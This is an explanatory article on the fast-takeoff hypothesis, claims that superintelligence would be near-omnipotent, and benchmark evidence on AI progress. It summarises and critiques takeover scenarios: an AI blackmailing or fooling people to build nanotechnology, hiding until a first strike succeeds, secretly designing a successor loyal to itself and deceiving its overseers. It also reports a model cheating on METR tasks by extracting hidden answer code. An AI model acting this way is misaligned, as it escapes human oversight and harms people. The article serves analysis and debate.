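# Fast takeoff ("foom"), claims of AI omnipotence, and the evidence on how quickly AI capabilities grow

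## What is the fast-takeoff hypothesis?

The fast-takeoff hypothesis is that artificial intelligence (AI) will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months or less. This transition is called the takeoff. People who hold the hypothesis expect a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do AI research build better AI systems, which then do the research better still. Progress that would have taken human researchers years could then arrive in months. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades it interested mainly philosophers and science-fiction writers. It is now a practical matter because AI companies already use their own models to write code and run experiments, and they aim to automate much more of the work.

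### From Good to "foom"

In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician and early computer scientist, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good left implicit that the process repeats, with each machine building a successor that is a better designer than itself.

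Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because he gave a reason to expect a loop but no reason to think its effect would be large. Researchers in most fields have found that each improvement is harder to find than the one before. If that holds here, the second machine is a better researcher than the first but also faces a harder problem, and if difficulty grows faster than ability, the gains shrink toward nothing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, makes this objection to Good directly. It adds that the loop can also stall at a bottleneck, a slow or scarce input that limits the whole process however plentiful the others are.

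In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Good had thought it more likely than not within the twentieth century. Vinge argued for speed by analogy with the human advantage over natural selection. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die with it, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such mental trials at far higher speeds would outpace people by a comparable margin. The analogy is strongest for problems that someone can simulate accurately, and much weaker for problems that require an experiment.

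Vinge called the event the Singularity, a word that John von Neumann had already used for a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge also described how it might fail to happen, with hardware progress levelling off because nobody managed to automate hardware design. Twelve years later, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) distinguished a "soft takeoff" from a "hard takeoff". A soft takeoff would take years, and people might dispute when it started and ended. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning.

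"Foom" entered the discussion in 2008, in a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson. The word imitates the sound of an explosion and refers to a very fast takeoff, of days to months, in which one AI system improves itself. Hanson granted that machines would eventually do nearly all mental work better than people. But he found it implausible that a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources could go within weeks from being weaker than one person with ordinary tools to overpowering everybody else. He argued that the rest of the world is innovating too, and that most of the feedback that speeds up one project would also speed up its rivals. This is an objection to foom more than to fast takeoff in general, since several companies could each make years of progress in months at the same time.

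### Bostrom's speeds and his formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate its usual scale in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A fast takeoff, on this scale, lasts minutes, hours or days. A moderate one lasts months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, and offered a simple ratio for thinking about which to expect:

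rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain requires. At first people supply most of the effort. Past a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so optimisation power grows as the system does. The pace of improvement then depends on recalcitrance. Suppose a system doubles in ability and puts in twice the effort. If the next gain takes the same effort as the last, the system keeps growing at a constant percentage rate. If the next gain takes twice as much effort, the system adds only the same amount each month as before. If gains keep taking less effort, the percentage rate itself rises.

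The ratio helps to organise the dispute but does little to settle it, because there is no agreed unit of intelligence. Ord uses chess programs as an example. Their Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line, while their odds of beating an opponent of fixed strength have grown exponentially. A claim that AI is speeding up, or that its gains are getting harder to find, can therefore depend on the choice of scale.

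### Three feedback loops

Recent work mostly avoids the unit problem by counting things that are easier to measure, mainly compute and algorithmic efficiency. Compute is the amount of calculation that a stock of chips can perform. AI developers use it for training, which builds a model; experiments, which test ideas for better models; and inference, which runs a finished model. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, in accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700. A developer can use such gains to train a more capable model on the same chips, and similar gains in inference allow more copies of a model to run at once. Both give the developer more research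 labour without new hardware.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three ways AI can feed back into its own development, each with its own delay. They also estimate how much each could increase "effective compute", a measure that counts better software as extra hardware, before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Estimated room for growth in effective compute |
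|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and other code | About three months to train a new leading model | About 13 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | The quality of chips, through research and design | Many months to adapt factories and produce a new stock of chips | About 6 more |
| Chip production | The number of chips, with robots building and running factories | Years to build a factory | About 5 more, and another 9 if industry captured all the sun's energy from space |

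The software loop has the shortest delay, and some of its steps are quicker than the table suggests, because fine-tuning an existing model takes far less time than training a new one. Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to take over software research first, since the work is entirely virtual and the companies that want to automate it already own the data and know the workflows. In chip research, specialists pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, and experiments need physical equipment. Replacing existing chips with a better design is also slow. Factories can begin printing a new design within weeks, but at the recent pace of sales by the chip designer Nvidia, they would need about twelve months to produce as many chips as the world already has. Chip production would be automated last because it requires robots that can mine, transport and build.

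If the software loop is strong enough by itself, it produces a software intelligence explosion, in which only the programs improve and the stock of chips stays fixed. If the loop is too weak, better chips or robot-built factories could still add enough to produce an explosion, though a less sudden one. Davidson and colleagues also point out that AI progress could become very fast without accelerating indefinitely. Replacing human researchers with AI might raise the pace sharply once, after which it would hold steady.

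### The hypothesis in 2026

Several prominent figures in AI put their names to the hypothesis in September 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. (R&D is research and development.) The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, "compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less". That threshold is looser than Bostrom's "fast" and includes the quicker of his moderate takeoffs. The paper concentrates on the software version because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

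The mechanism Chan and colleagues describe starts with the size of the research workforce. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, Chan and colleagues put the range at 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost about as much to run as today's models. It also covers only labour. A laboratory with millions of extra researchers and no extra chips would have trouble giving them all experiments to run.

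This workforce would then produce better AI systems, which would enlarge the workforce again. Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could slow the cycle: ideas may become harder to find, AI development needs compute and data, some tasks may resist automation, and long training runs take time no matter who designs them. In their illustrative calculation, which assumes full automation and ignores the other frictions, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half. AI would then advance as far in about five weeks as it now does in a year. The calculation uses central estimates of how well research effort turns into better software. For two of the three fields of AI research behind those estimates, the margin of error includes values at which progress would fade instead.

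The authors regard their evidence as preliminary, and other specialists are divided. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop of AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters held in July 2025. The participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but disagreed on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. More data may not resolve this quickly, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works and can interpret the same results differently.

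Some of the disagreement is only verbal. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for a case in which AI capabilities reach infinity in a finite time. Certain equations behave this way. If a first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, then infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to do this; the equations would stop fitting first. Chan and colleagues' definition of an explosion requires much less. Cunningham and colleagues use another term, "self-sustaining acceleration", for the possibility that interests them most, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in the number of human researchers or in computing power.

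"Recursive self-improvement" broadly means AI systems building better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, but people use the term differently. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, observe that some people apply it to any feedback from AI into AI research, while others apply it only to feedback that produces faster-than-exponential growth or needs no human help. In the loosest sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun, but that does not show whether a takeoff will follow. A survey of the field, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), adds that a larger gain in one generation of AI does not necessarily shorten the wait for the next.

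### Speed, height and power

The fast-takeoff hypothesis is a claim about how quickly AI capabilities would grow. People often confuse it with claims about how capable AI would be when the growth stopped and how much such an AI could do in the world. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for the others.

Ord describes a plausible course in which AI progress speeds up as machines replace people in research, continues at a high steady rate once each round of improvement can get no shorter, and then levels off. It could level off early, because of some weakness in the AI that started the process or because training data lack what a system would need to learn certain skills. It could also level off very late. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software improvements alone could produce about four advances as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, if extra effective compute continues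 to yield as much capability as it has recently. That would be an enormous but finite change. Ord writes that even an optimal reasoner "would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent". It would have to run experiments to learn some things, it could lose a game from a bad enough starting position, and it might find chaotic systems impossible to predict.

Even if AI rapidly improved its own software, it would not necessarily gain the almost unlimited command over matter that some proponents have attributed to a superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues allow for AI that becomes much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other valuable work. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI better than people at everything might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. In some cases, though, greater ability could quickly bring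 greater power. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and administer each dose of vaccine.

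## What powers have been claimed for an AI that takes off?

The boldest claims about what a superintelligence could do come mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky. He has described an AI that starts with little more than an internet connection and within about a week has the tools to rearrange planets. This comes close to claiming that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be omnipotent, able to do nearly anything physics allows almost at once. Other well-known takeoff stories are much slower, with the AI depending for years on human workers, factories and politics. Critics have often treated all these stories as one belief in a godlike machine.

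### A week to nanotechnology

Yudkowsky gave the physical argument most fully in his chapter on AI for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He first notes that nerve cells fire at most about a thousand times a second and that their signals travel at about a half-millionth of the speed of light. He concludes that physics would permit a brain that computed a million times faster than a human one, which would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds.

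An obvious reply is that a fast thinker with slow hands cannot do much. Yudkowsky answers that hands need not be slow. Molecules react in tiny fractions of a second, and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had analysed molecular manipulators that would perform more than a million operations a second. A fast mind that had to work through slow human helpers would therefore look for the shortest way to build fast tools. Yudkowsky imagines one:

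1. The AI learns to design proteins that do particular jobs, and works out the DNA sequences that encode them.
2. It emails the sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order, some of them within 72 hours.
3. It pays, blackmails or fools somebody into mixing the vials that arrive.
4. The proteins assemble into a crude machine that can take instructions, perhaps from a speaker attached to the beaker.
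5. That machine builds a better one, and so on up to molecular nanotechnology, machinery that can build things atom by atom.

He puts the total at "on the order of a week" from when the AI can solve the protein problem. After that, the AI "could (potentially) rewrite the solar system unopposed". A friendly AI with the same tools could presumably solve any problem that can be solved "either by moving atoms or by creative thinking".

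The scenario takes only a week because it assumes that almost nothing goes wrong. A 72-hour turnaround leaves time for about two deliveries, so the first machine has to work more or less at the first attempt. Yudkowsky thinks this is possible because the AI would have had nearly 20,000 years of thinking time in that week. Chemists and engineers would have to judge whether such machines could be built at all. Yudkowsky also warns that each added detail makes a story less probable, and says of the possible routes, "I do not know. I am not that smart." If one route failed, he would expect the AI to find another.

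Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related claim about knowledge in his short story *That Alien Message* (May 2008), in which humanity stands in for the fast AI. Slow, rather unintelligent aliens make stars flicker to send pictures of their world, one every ten years. Humans work out much of the physics of the aliens' universe from the first three pictures. Much later, they persuade the aliens to let them onto the alien internet and follow the same mail-order route to nanotechnology. This takes three alien days, or half a billion human years, from the first conversation.

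Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity "as a hypothesis" by the third frame, though it might not be the leading one. Some readers have remembered the passage as making a much stronger claim, that an AI could infer the laws of physics from a single frame. Thinking of a theory is easier than knowing that it is true, because many other theories would fit three frames of video equally well. Before the people in the story build anything, they also read the aliens' physics papers, so they rely on experiments others have done as well as on the pictures.

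Bostrom reprinted the mail-order route almost word for word in *Superintelligence*. In his own, more general takeover story, an AI improves itself until it excels at hacking, persuasion, strategy and inventing new technology. It then prepares in secret and acts openly once it no longer needs to hide. In one version, hidden nanofactories around the world produce nerve gas or mosquito-like robots at a preset time. In another, the AI ignores people and covers the Earth's surface with solar panels and reactors, perhaps "within days or weeks", and people die because they have nowhere left to live. Bostrom gives no figure for how long the secret preparation would last. He treats the AI's physical starting point as almost irrelevant, because "a superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands". He thinks one pliable human accomplice would probably be enough to get it started.

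Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) has the starkest version. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.) In the later edition from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, the factory in the beaker leads to "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that run on sunlight and copy themselves from the elements in air. They spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and strike on a timer, so that everyone dies "within the same second". Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model", meaning that a real superintelligence could do at least this well.

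The story rests on a general claim that a system with "sufficiently high cognitive powers" and a modest channel to the outside world would easily reach overpowering capabilities without human infrastructure. The claim is very hard to test because Yudkowsky does not say how high is sufficient, so if an AI tried this and failed, he could reply that it was not yet intelligent enough. His supporting example is AlphaFold 2, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. Critics had asked how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized supercomputers, and AlphaFold 2 showed that such computers were not needed. But predicting a protein's shape is a much smaller task than designing a set of proteins that assemble into a working factory.

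### Years of factories and politics

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he expects the equivalent of about 100 million automated researchers to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. In his scenario, the resulting superintelligence works out how to control robots. AIs first direct human factory workers, and later robots run the factories alone. A century of research is done in a few years, and the economy grows by 30% a year or more. Aschenbrenner compares the military advantage of having superintelligence to that of a modern army over a nineteenth-century brigade with horses and bayonets. He thinks whoever controls the AI could quite possibly overthrow the US government, for instance by hacking its systems, winning over generals, or paying someone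 in bitcoin to make a biological weapon.

Aschenbrenner allows for several delays. He finds an "overnight" explosion implausible because a million times more researchers would still share a limited supply of compute for their experiments. Robots might take a few extra years, and regulation could reserve some jobs for humans. He had a financial interest in the forecast. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays.

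*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives the most detailed timetable. By late 2027 a fictional company, OpenBrain, has a system called Agent-4 that makes a year's worth of AI research breakthroughs every week, as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) summarizes it. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's. In December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people have nuclear weapons and could probably still "pull the plug", so it gains control by making itself useful to officials and winning their trust.

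The physical economy then grows in special economic zones, where Agent-5 directs human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. Their economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the human economy makes it grow faster. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor, which kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030, a little over two and a half years after Agent-5 appears. Some of this delay is the AI's choice, because it is written to care more about reliability than speed, so the timetable is not an estimate of the fastest possible takeover. AI 2027 also has a second ending, in which OpenBrain slows down and shuts Agent-4 off. When a reporter asked Kokotajlo what would happen after 2027, he said he was not sure.

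Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, also tell a slower story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their AI escapes from its developer, uses money and human helpers, and spreads an engineered disease before it has advanced machines of its own. They offer this as an illustration, and think the outcome is easier to predict than the route. MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* outlines a similar story about an artificial superintelligence (ASI). People could still defeat the AI at first, so it hides until it is confident that a first strike would succeed, and meanwhile tries to acquire more hardware.

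| Text | How long the AI takes | Main means | Limit the author admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's chapter (2008) | About a week after it can design proteins | Mail-order DNA, then nanotechnology | The route is guesswork |
| *That Alien Message* (2008) | Three days from the first conversation | Persuasion, hacking, then the same route | Each new bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the possibilities |
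| Bostrom (2014) | Secret preparation of unstated length, then perhaps days or weeks | Hacking, persuasion, new weapons | It needs a first pair of hands and a world without rival AIs |
| *AGI Ruin* (2022) | No timetable; the final strike takes a second | Self-copying "diamondoid bacteria" | Learning has upper bounds, though very high ones |
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | A year or less to superintelligence, then some years | Robots, industry, weapons | Compute, robotics and regulation cause delays |
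| *AI 2027* (2025) | A little over two and a half years from Agent-5 to the takeover | Political influence, robot factories, disease | The AI is not omniscient, and people could at first shut it down |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Much longer than a week | Human helpers, disease, then advanced machines | Nobody can predict the actual route |

### The charge of belief in a god

Maciej Ceglowski, a web developer, made the charge in *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk published on his site, Idle Words. He describes the standard example of a badly designed AI, a machine that turns the universe into paper clips, as improving itself "to Godlike powers", and he compares superintelligence to an all-powerful genie. Later in the talk, he calls the whole idea "a form of religion", in a passage that Baldur Bjarnason (2023) quoted as "still accurate". The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly objected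 in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that the disaster stories depend on people being clever enough to design an omniscient and omnipotent AI, yet foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it.

Yudkowsky's language can be read as a claim that a superintelligence would be omnipotent. In his 2008 chapter he considers three ways to picture one: as a human genius, as a civilisation centuries ahead of ours, or as a different species, in which case "AIs have magic". By magic he means physical technology that we couldn't understand, as a wolf can't understand a gun. He thinks this third picture is probably the most accurate. He also advises designers to treat absolute power as "a conservative engineering assumption", much as an engineer designs a bridge for a heavier load than it will ever carry. This is a partial defence, because designing for absolute power doesn't imply expecting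 it. But in the same chapter he gives three reasons for assuming arbitrarily large jumps in intelligence, and one of them is that he thinks large jumps are likely.

The charge of claiming "godlike" powers for AI fits Yudkowsky's texts of 2008 and 2022 and the nanotechnology versions of Bostrom's story if "godlike" means near-total control of matter within days, but not if it means unlimited power. Yudkowsky accepts that a finite amount of data can support only so many conclusions, and Bostrom calculates how many stars a civilisation could ever reach, given the speed of light and the expansion of the universe. These limits are too remote to protect anyone. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* makes this point by comparison with a supernova, whose power is also limited but still far too great for a flame-retardant suit to help.

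Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo's group explicitly claim less. Aschenbrenner compares a takeover to the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and Incas by a few hundred men who "didn't have god-like power" but had better technology and more cunning. A footnote in *AI 2027* on Agent-5's intelligence begins, "This doesn't make it omniscient, of course." Some people remain better than Agent-5 at niche skills for a short while, because it has only a few months of experience in most professions. New medicines still have to wait for regulators. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Forethought, a research group that takes a fast takeoff seriously, lists problems such as the rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space, and expects superintelligence to help with some but not all of them. The charge of believing in a god doesn't apply to these writers, though some still expect an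 AI that could overthrow governments or kill everyone.

Several of Ceglowski's arguments don't address what Bostrom claims. In Ceglowski's summary of Bostrom's premises, an AI improves itself only until it reaches "a natural limit", so the genie is Ceglowski's addition. His main example is a robot so funny that humanity dies laughing at its jokes, which he himself calls a caricature. He also argues that Stephen Hawking, for all his intelligence, could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and that an AI on a server would likewise depend on persuading people. But the AI in Bostrom's story needs only one willing helper among billions of people, which is much easier than moving one particular reluctant cat. The objection is stronger against stories in which an AI must win over a whole government. Ceglowski also cites the Australian army's failure to wipe out emus with machine guns in the 1930s.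 This shows that intelligence and weapons do not guarantee success, although the army could give up without losing much and was not trying to prevent a takeover.

Pinker's objection also doesn't apply to these texts, because none of them describes people designing an omnipotent machine and then handing over control. The AI gains most of its power after people have built it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain tests and monitors its systems, but they deceive the people in charge. A critic can doubt that an AI would manage such a deception, but that is a different objection from Pinker's.

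Others have used religious language without making a detailed case. The science writer John Horgan introduced the Scientific American interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* by comparing Yudkowsky's beliefs to belief in the resurrection of Jesus. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) asked his guest, Kokotajlo, whether humans would merge with "some kind of machine god"; the phrase was Douthat's. A resemblance to religion is a reason to examine an argument more carefully, but it doesn't show which step is wrong.

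### The steps an omnipotence claim needs

An AI could go from improving its own software to doing almost anything physics allows, almost at once, only if all of the following were true:

1. AI research accelerates itself, although ideas become harder to find. Even Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the returns to this kind of self-improvement as an open question.
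2. There is enough compute. The AI must be able to test its ideas and run many copies of itself on chips that already exist, since new ones take months or years to make.
3. The AI can learn what it needs without slow experiments. In the mail-order story it must design a working nanomachine almost entirely by thinking.
4. It can build quickly. Self-copying nanotechnology is one way to do this. Robot factories that double in number every year are far too slow for an omnipotence claim, though they would transform the economy.
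5. Nobody can stop it. People must fail to notice or fail to act, and no other AI of similar ability can stand in the way. Bostrom simply supposes that there are no such rivals.

The first two steps take place inside AI companies, and the others mostly outside them. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, makes a similar distinction. Some bottlenecks, such as compute, slow AI progress itself, while others, such as regulation and the time it takes to build a factory, slow AI's effects on the economy. Evidence that AI companies have overcome the first kind therefore doesn't show that the second kind has been overcome.

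The claim depends on every step holding, so it can be improbable even when each step looks likely. As an illustration, if each step had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a chance of about 17%. There may also be several ways to achieve each step. If proteins cannot form a nanofactory, for example, an AI might find some other way to build quickly.

The consequences would also depend on which step failed. If AI research does not accelerate itself, there may be no fast takeoff. If only construction is slow, AI could still become far more capable than people within months, but it would need human workers and factories for years afterwards, which would give people more chances to notice a threat and shut the system down. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the AI is not shut down because it becomes so useful and so well trusted that hardly anyone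 in power wants to stop it.

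## Have AI capabilities started to grow faster?

If AI were already speeding up AI research, new models should be improving faster than they used to. On most measures they are. Since about 2024 the best models have improved two to three times as fast as before, at least in programming and mathematics. It is much harder to tell whether the pace is still rising. Faster improvement can also have other causes, such as a better training method.

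Most of the evidence comes from two metrics. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the difficulty of the tasks it can do, expressed in hours of human work. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### Measuring AI in hours of human work

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. It is not how long the model can work alone, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can complete. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in a METR paper and estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes.

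The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, ranging from about a second's work to more than 20 hours' work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the timings. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do a task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where METR has no reliable timing, it mostly relies on an expert's estimate. The model then attempts each task several times, a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and METR fits a curve to the results:

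chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. The same curve gives the much shorter task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. If β is 0.6, for example, a model with a ten-hour horizon has an 80% chance of success on tasks of about one hour. Success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third and never completed another third.

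In METR's January figures, the best models' time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, every 131 days since 2023 (with an uncertainty range of 107 to 161), and every 89 days since 2024. Some of the apparent speed-up depends on the choice of tasks, because the older suite gave longer doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 since 2024. Errors in estimating how long the tasks take humans have less effect on the trend. If METR overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the growth rate would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertain timings and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

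A model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do any professional's day of work. METR times people who are new to each task, so their times are closer to those of a freelancer or new employee than to those of somebody who knows the project. The tasks also have clear goals that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and looser standards. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

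Each doubling of the time horizon also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models' horizons passed through most of the two-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025. If Fithian is right, horizon growth overstated progress in those years, and the equally fast growth since then reflects more improvement than it did before.

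### A test that ran out of hard tasks

By early 2026 METR had few tasks left that the best models could not do. Its January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

In March, METR (2026) showed how sensitive such an estimate is to the data used. Leaving out the 15% or so of tasks that are publicly available cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them. In another check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its estimated horizon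 fell to nine hours. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve of success rate against task length shallower, and a shallower curve stays above 50% for longer tasks.

In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The following month, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted attempts in which it cheated.

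METR released a revised test suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks on November 20, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported new results that day in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. That doubling time is about 110 days, somewhat longer than the 89 days METR calculated in January for models since 2024. The two suites differ too much for a close comparison, but the new figure is evidence of fast growth and gives no sign that the growth rate is still rising.

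Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can mark the answers. They have no automatic way to check the choice of a research direction, which may take months to prove good or bad. This matters for a fast takeoff because an AI that replaced human researchers would have to make such choices well.

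### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI avoids a fixed ceiling by combining many tests. It uses a statistical method, also used in school exams, that gives each test a difficulty and each model an ability, choosing the values that best fit the results. Epoch can add harder tests as models master the old ones, as long as enough models have taken both. On this arbitrary scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

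Epoch reported in a September 2026 data insight that the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 on November 9, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous high, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it the following week. The 24-point gain from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 took 15 months, a rate of about 19 points a year. That is faster than the trend, but a rate calculated from two models depends heavily on which two are chosen. The scores can also change. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, published before Fable 5.2 came out, gave GPT-6 Astra 166, three points below the later figure, a difference equal to more than two months of progress at 14 points a year.

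A single score also does not show how a model's abilities differ between skills. On separate versions of the index, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, below the 167 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. High scores also do not guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

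In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that both yardsticks share the problem Ord illustrated with chess ratings, which is that a small rise in score may reflect a huge gain in ability, or the reverse. Lewis concludes that no existing measure can show how fast AI capability in general is growing. His objection applies equally to claims that progress has stalled. It is weaker against narrower claims, such as the claim that the length of programming task AI can complete now doubles in half the time it once did.

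Neither measure takes much account of cost. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For some scores, it has fallen much faster. The cost of getting 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents in under 18 months, a 750-fold drop. But a 13-fold fall every year is a constant exponential rate, so Epoch's estimate does not show acceleration.

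### Three kinds of growth that look alike

Under steady exponential growth, a quantity always takes the same time to double. Growth can also speed up once, switching to a shorter doubling time and staying there. In a third pattern, every doubling is quicker than the last, which is what the strongest versions of the fast-takeoff hypothesis require. The table illustrates these patterns with three imaginary AI companies whose models all start with a time horizon of one hour.

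| Time since start | Steady: doubles every 4 months | One speed-up: doubles every 5 months, then every 3 after month 6 | Continual acceleration: first doubling takes 5 months, each later one 15% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 hours | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 12 months | 8 hours | 9.2 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 24 months | 64 hours | 147 hours | 228 hours |
| 30 months | 181 hours | 588 hours | About 18,000 hours |

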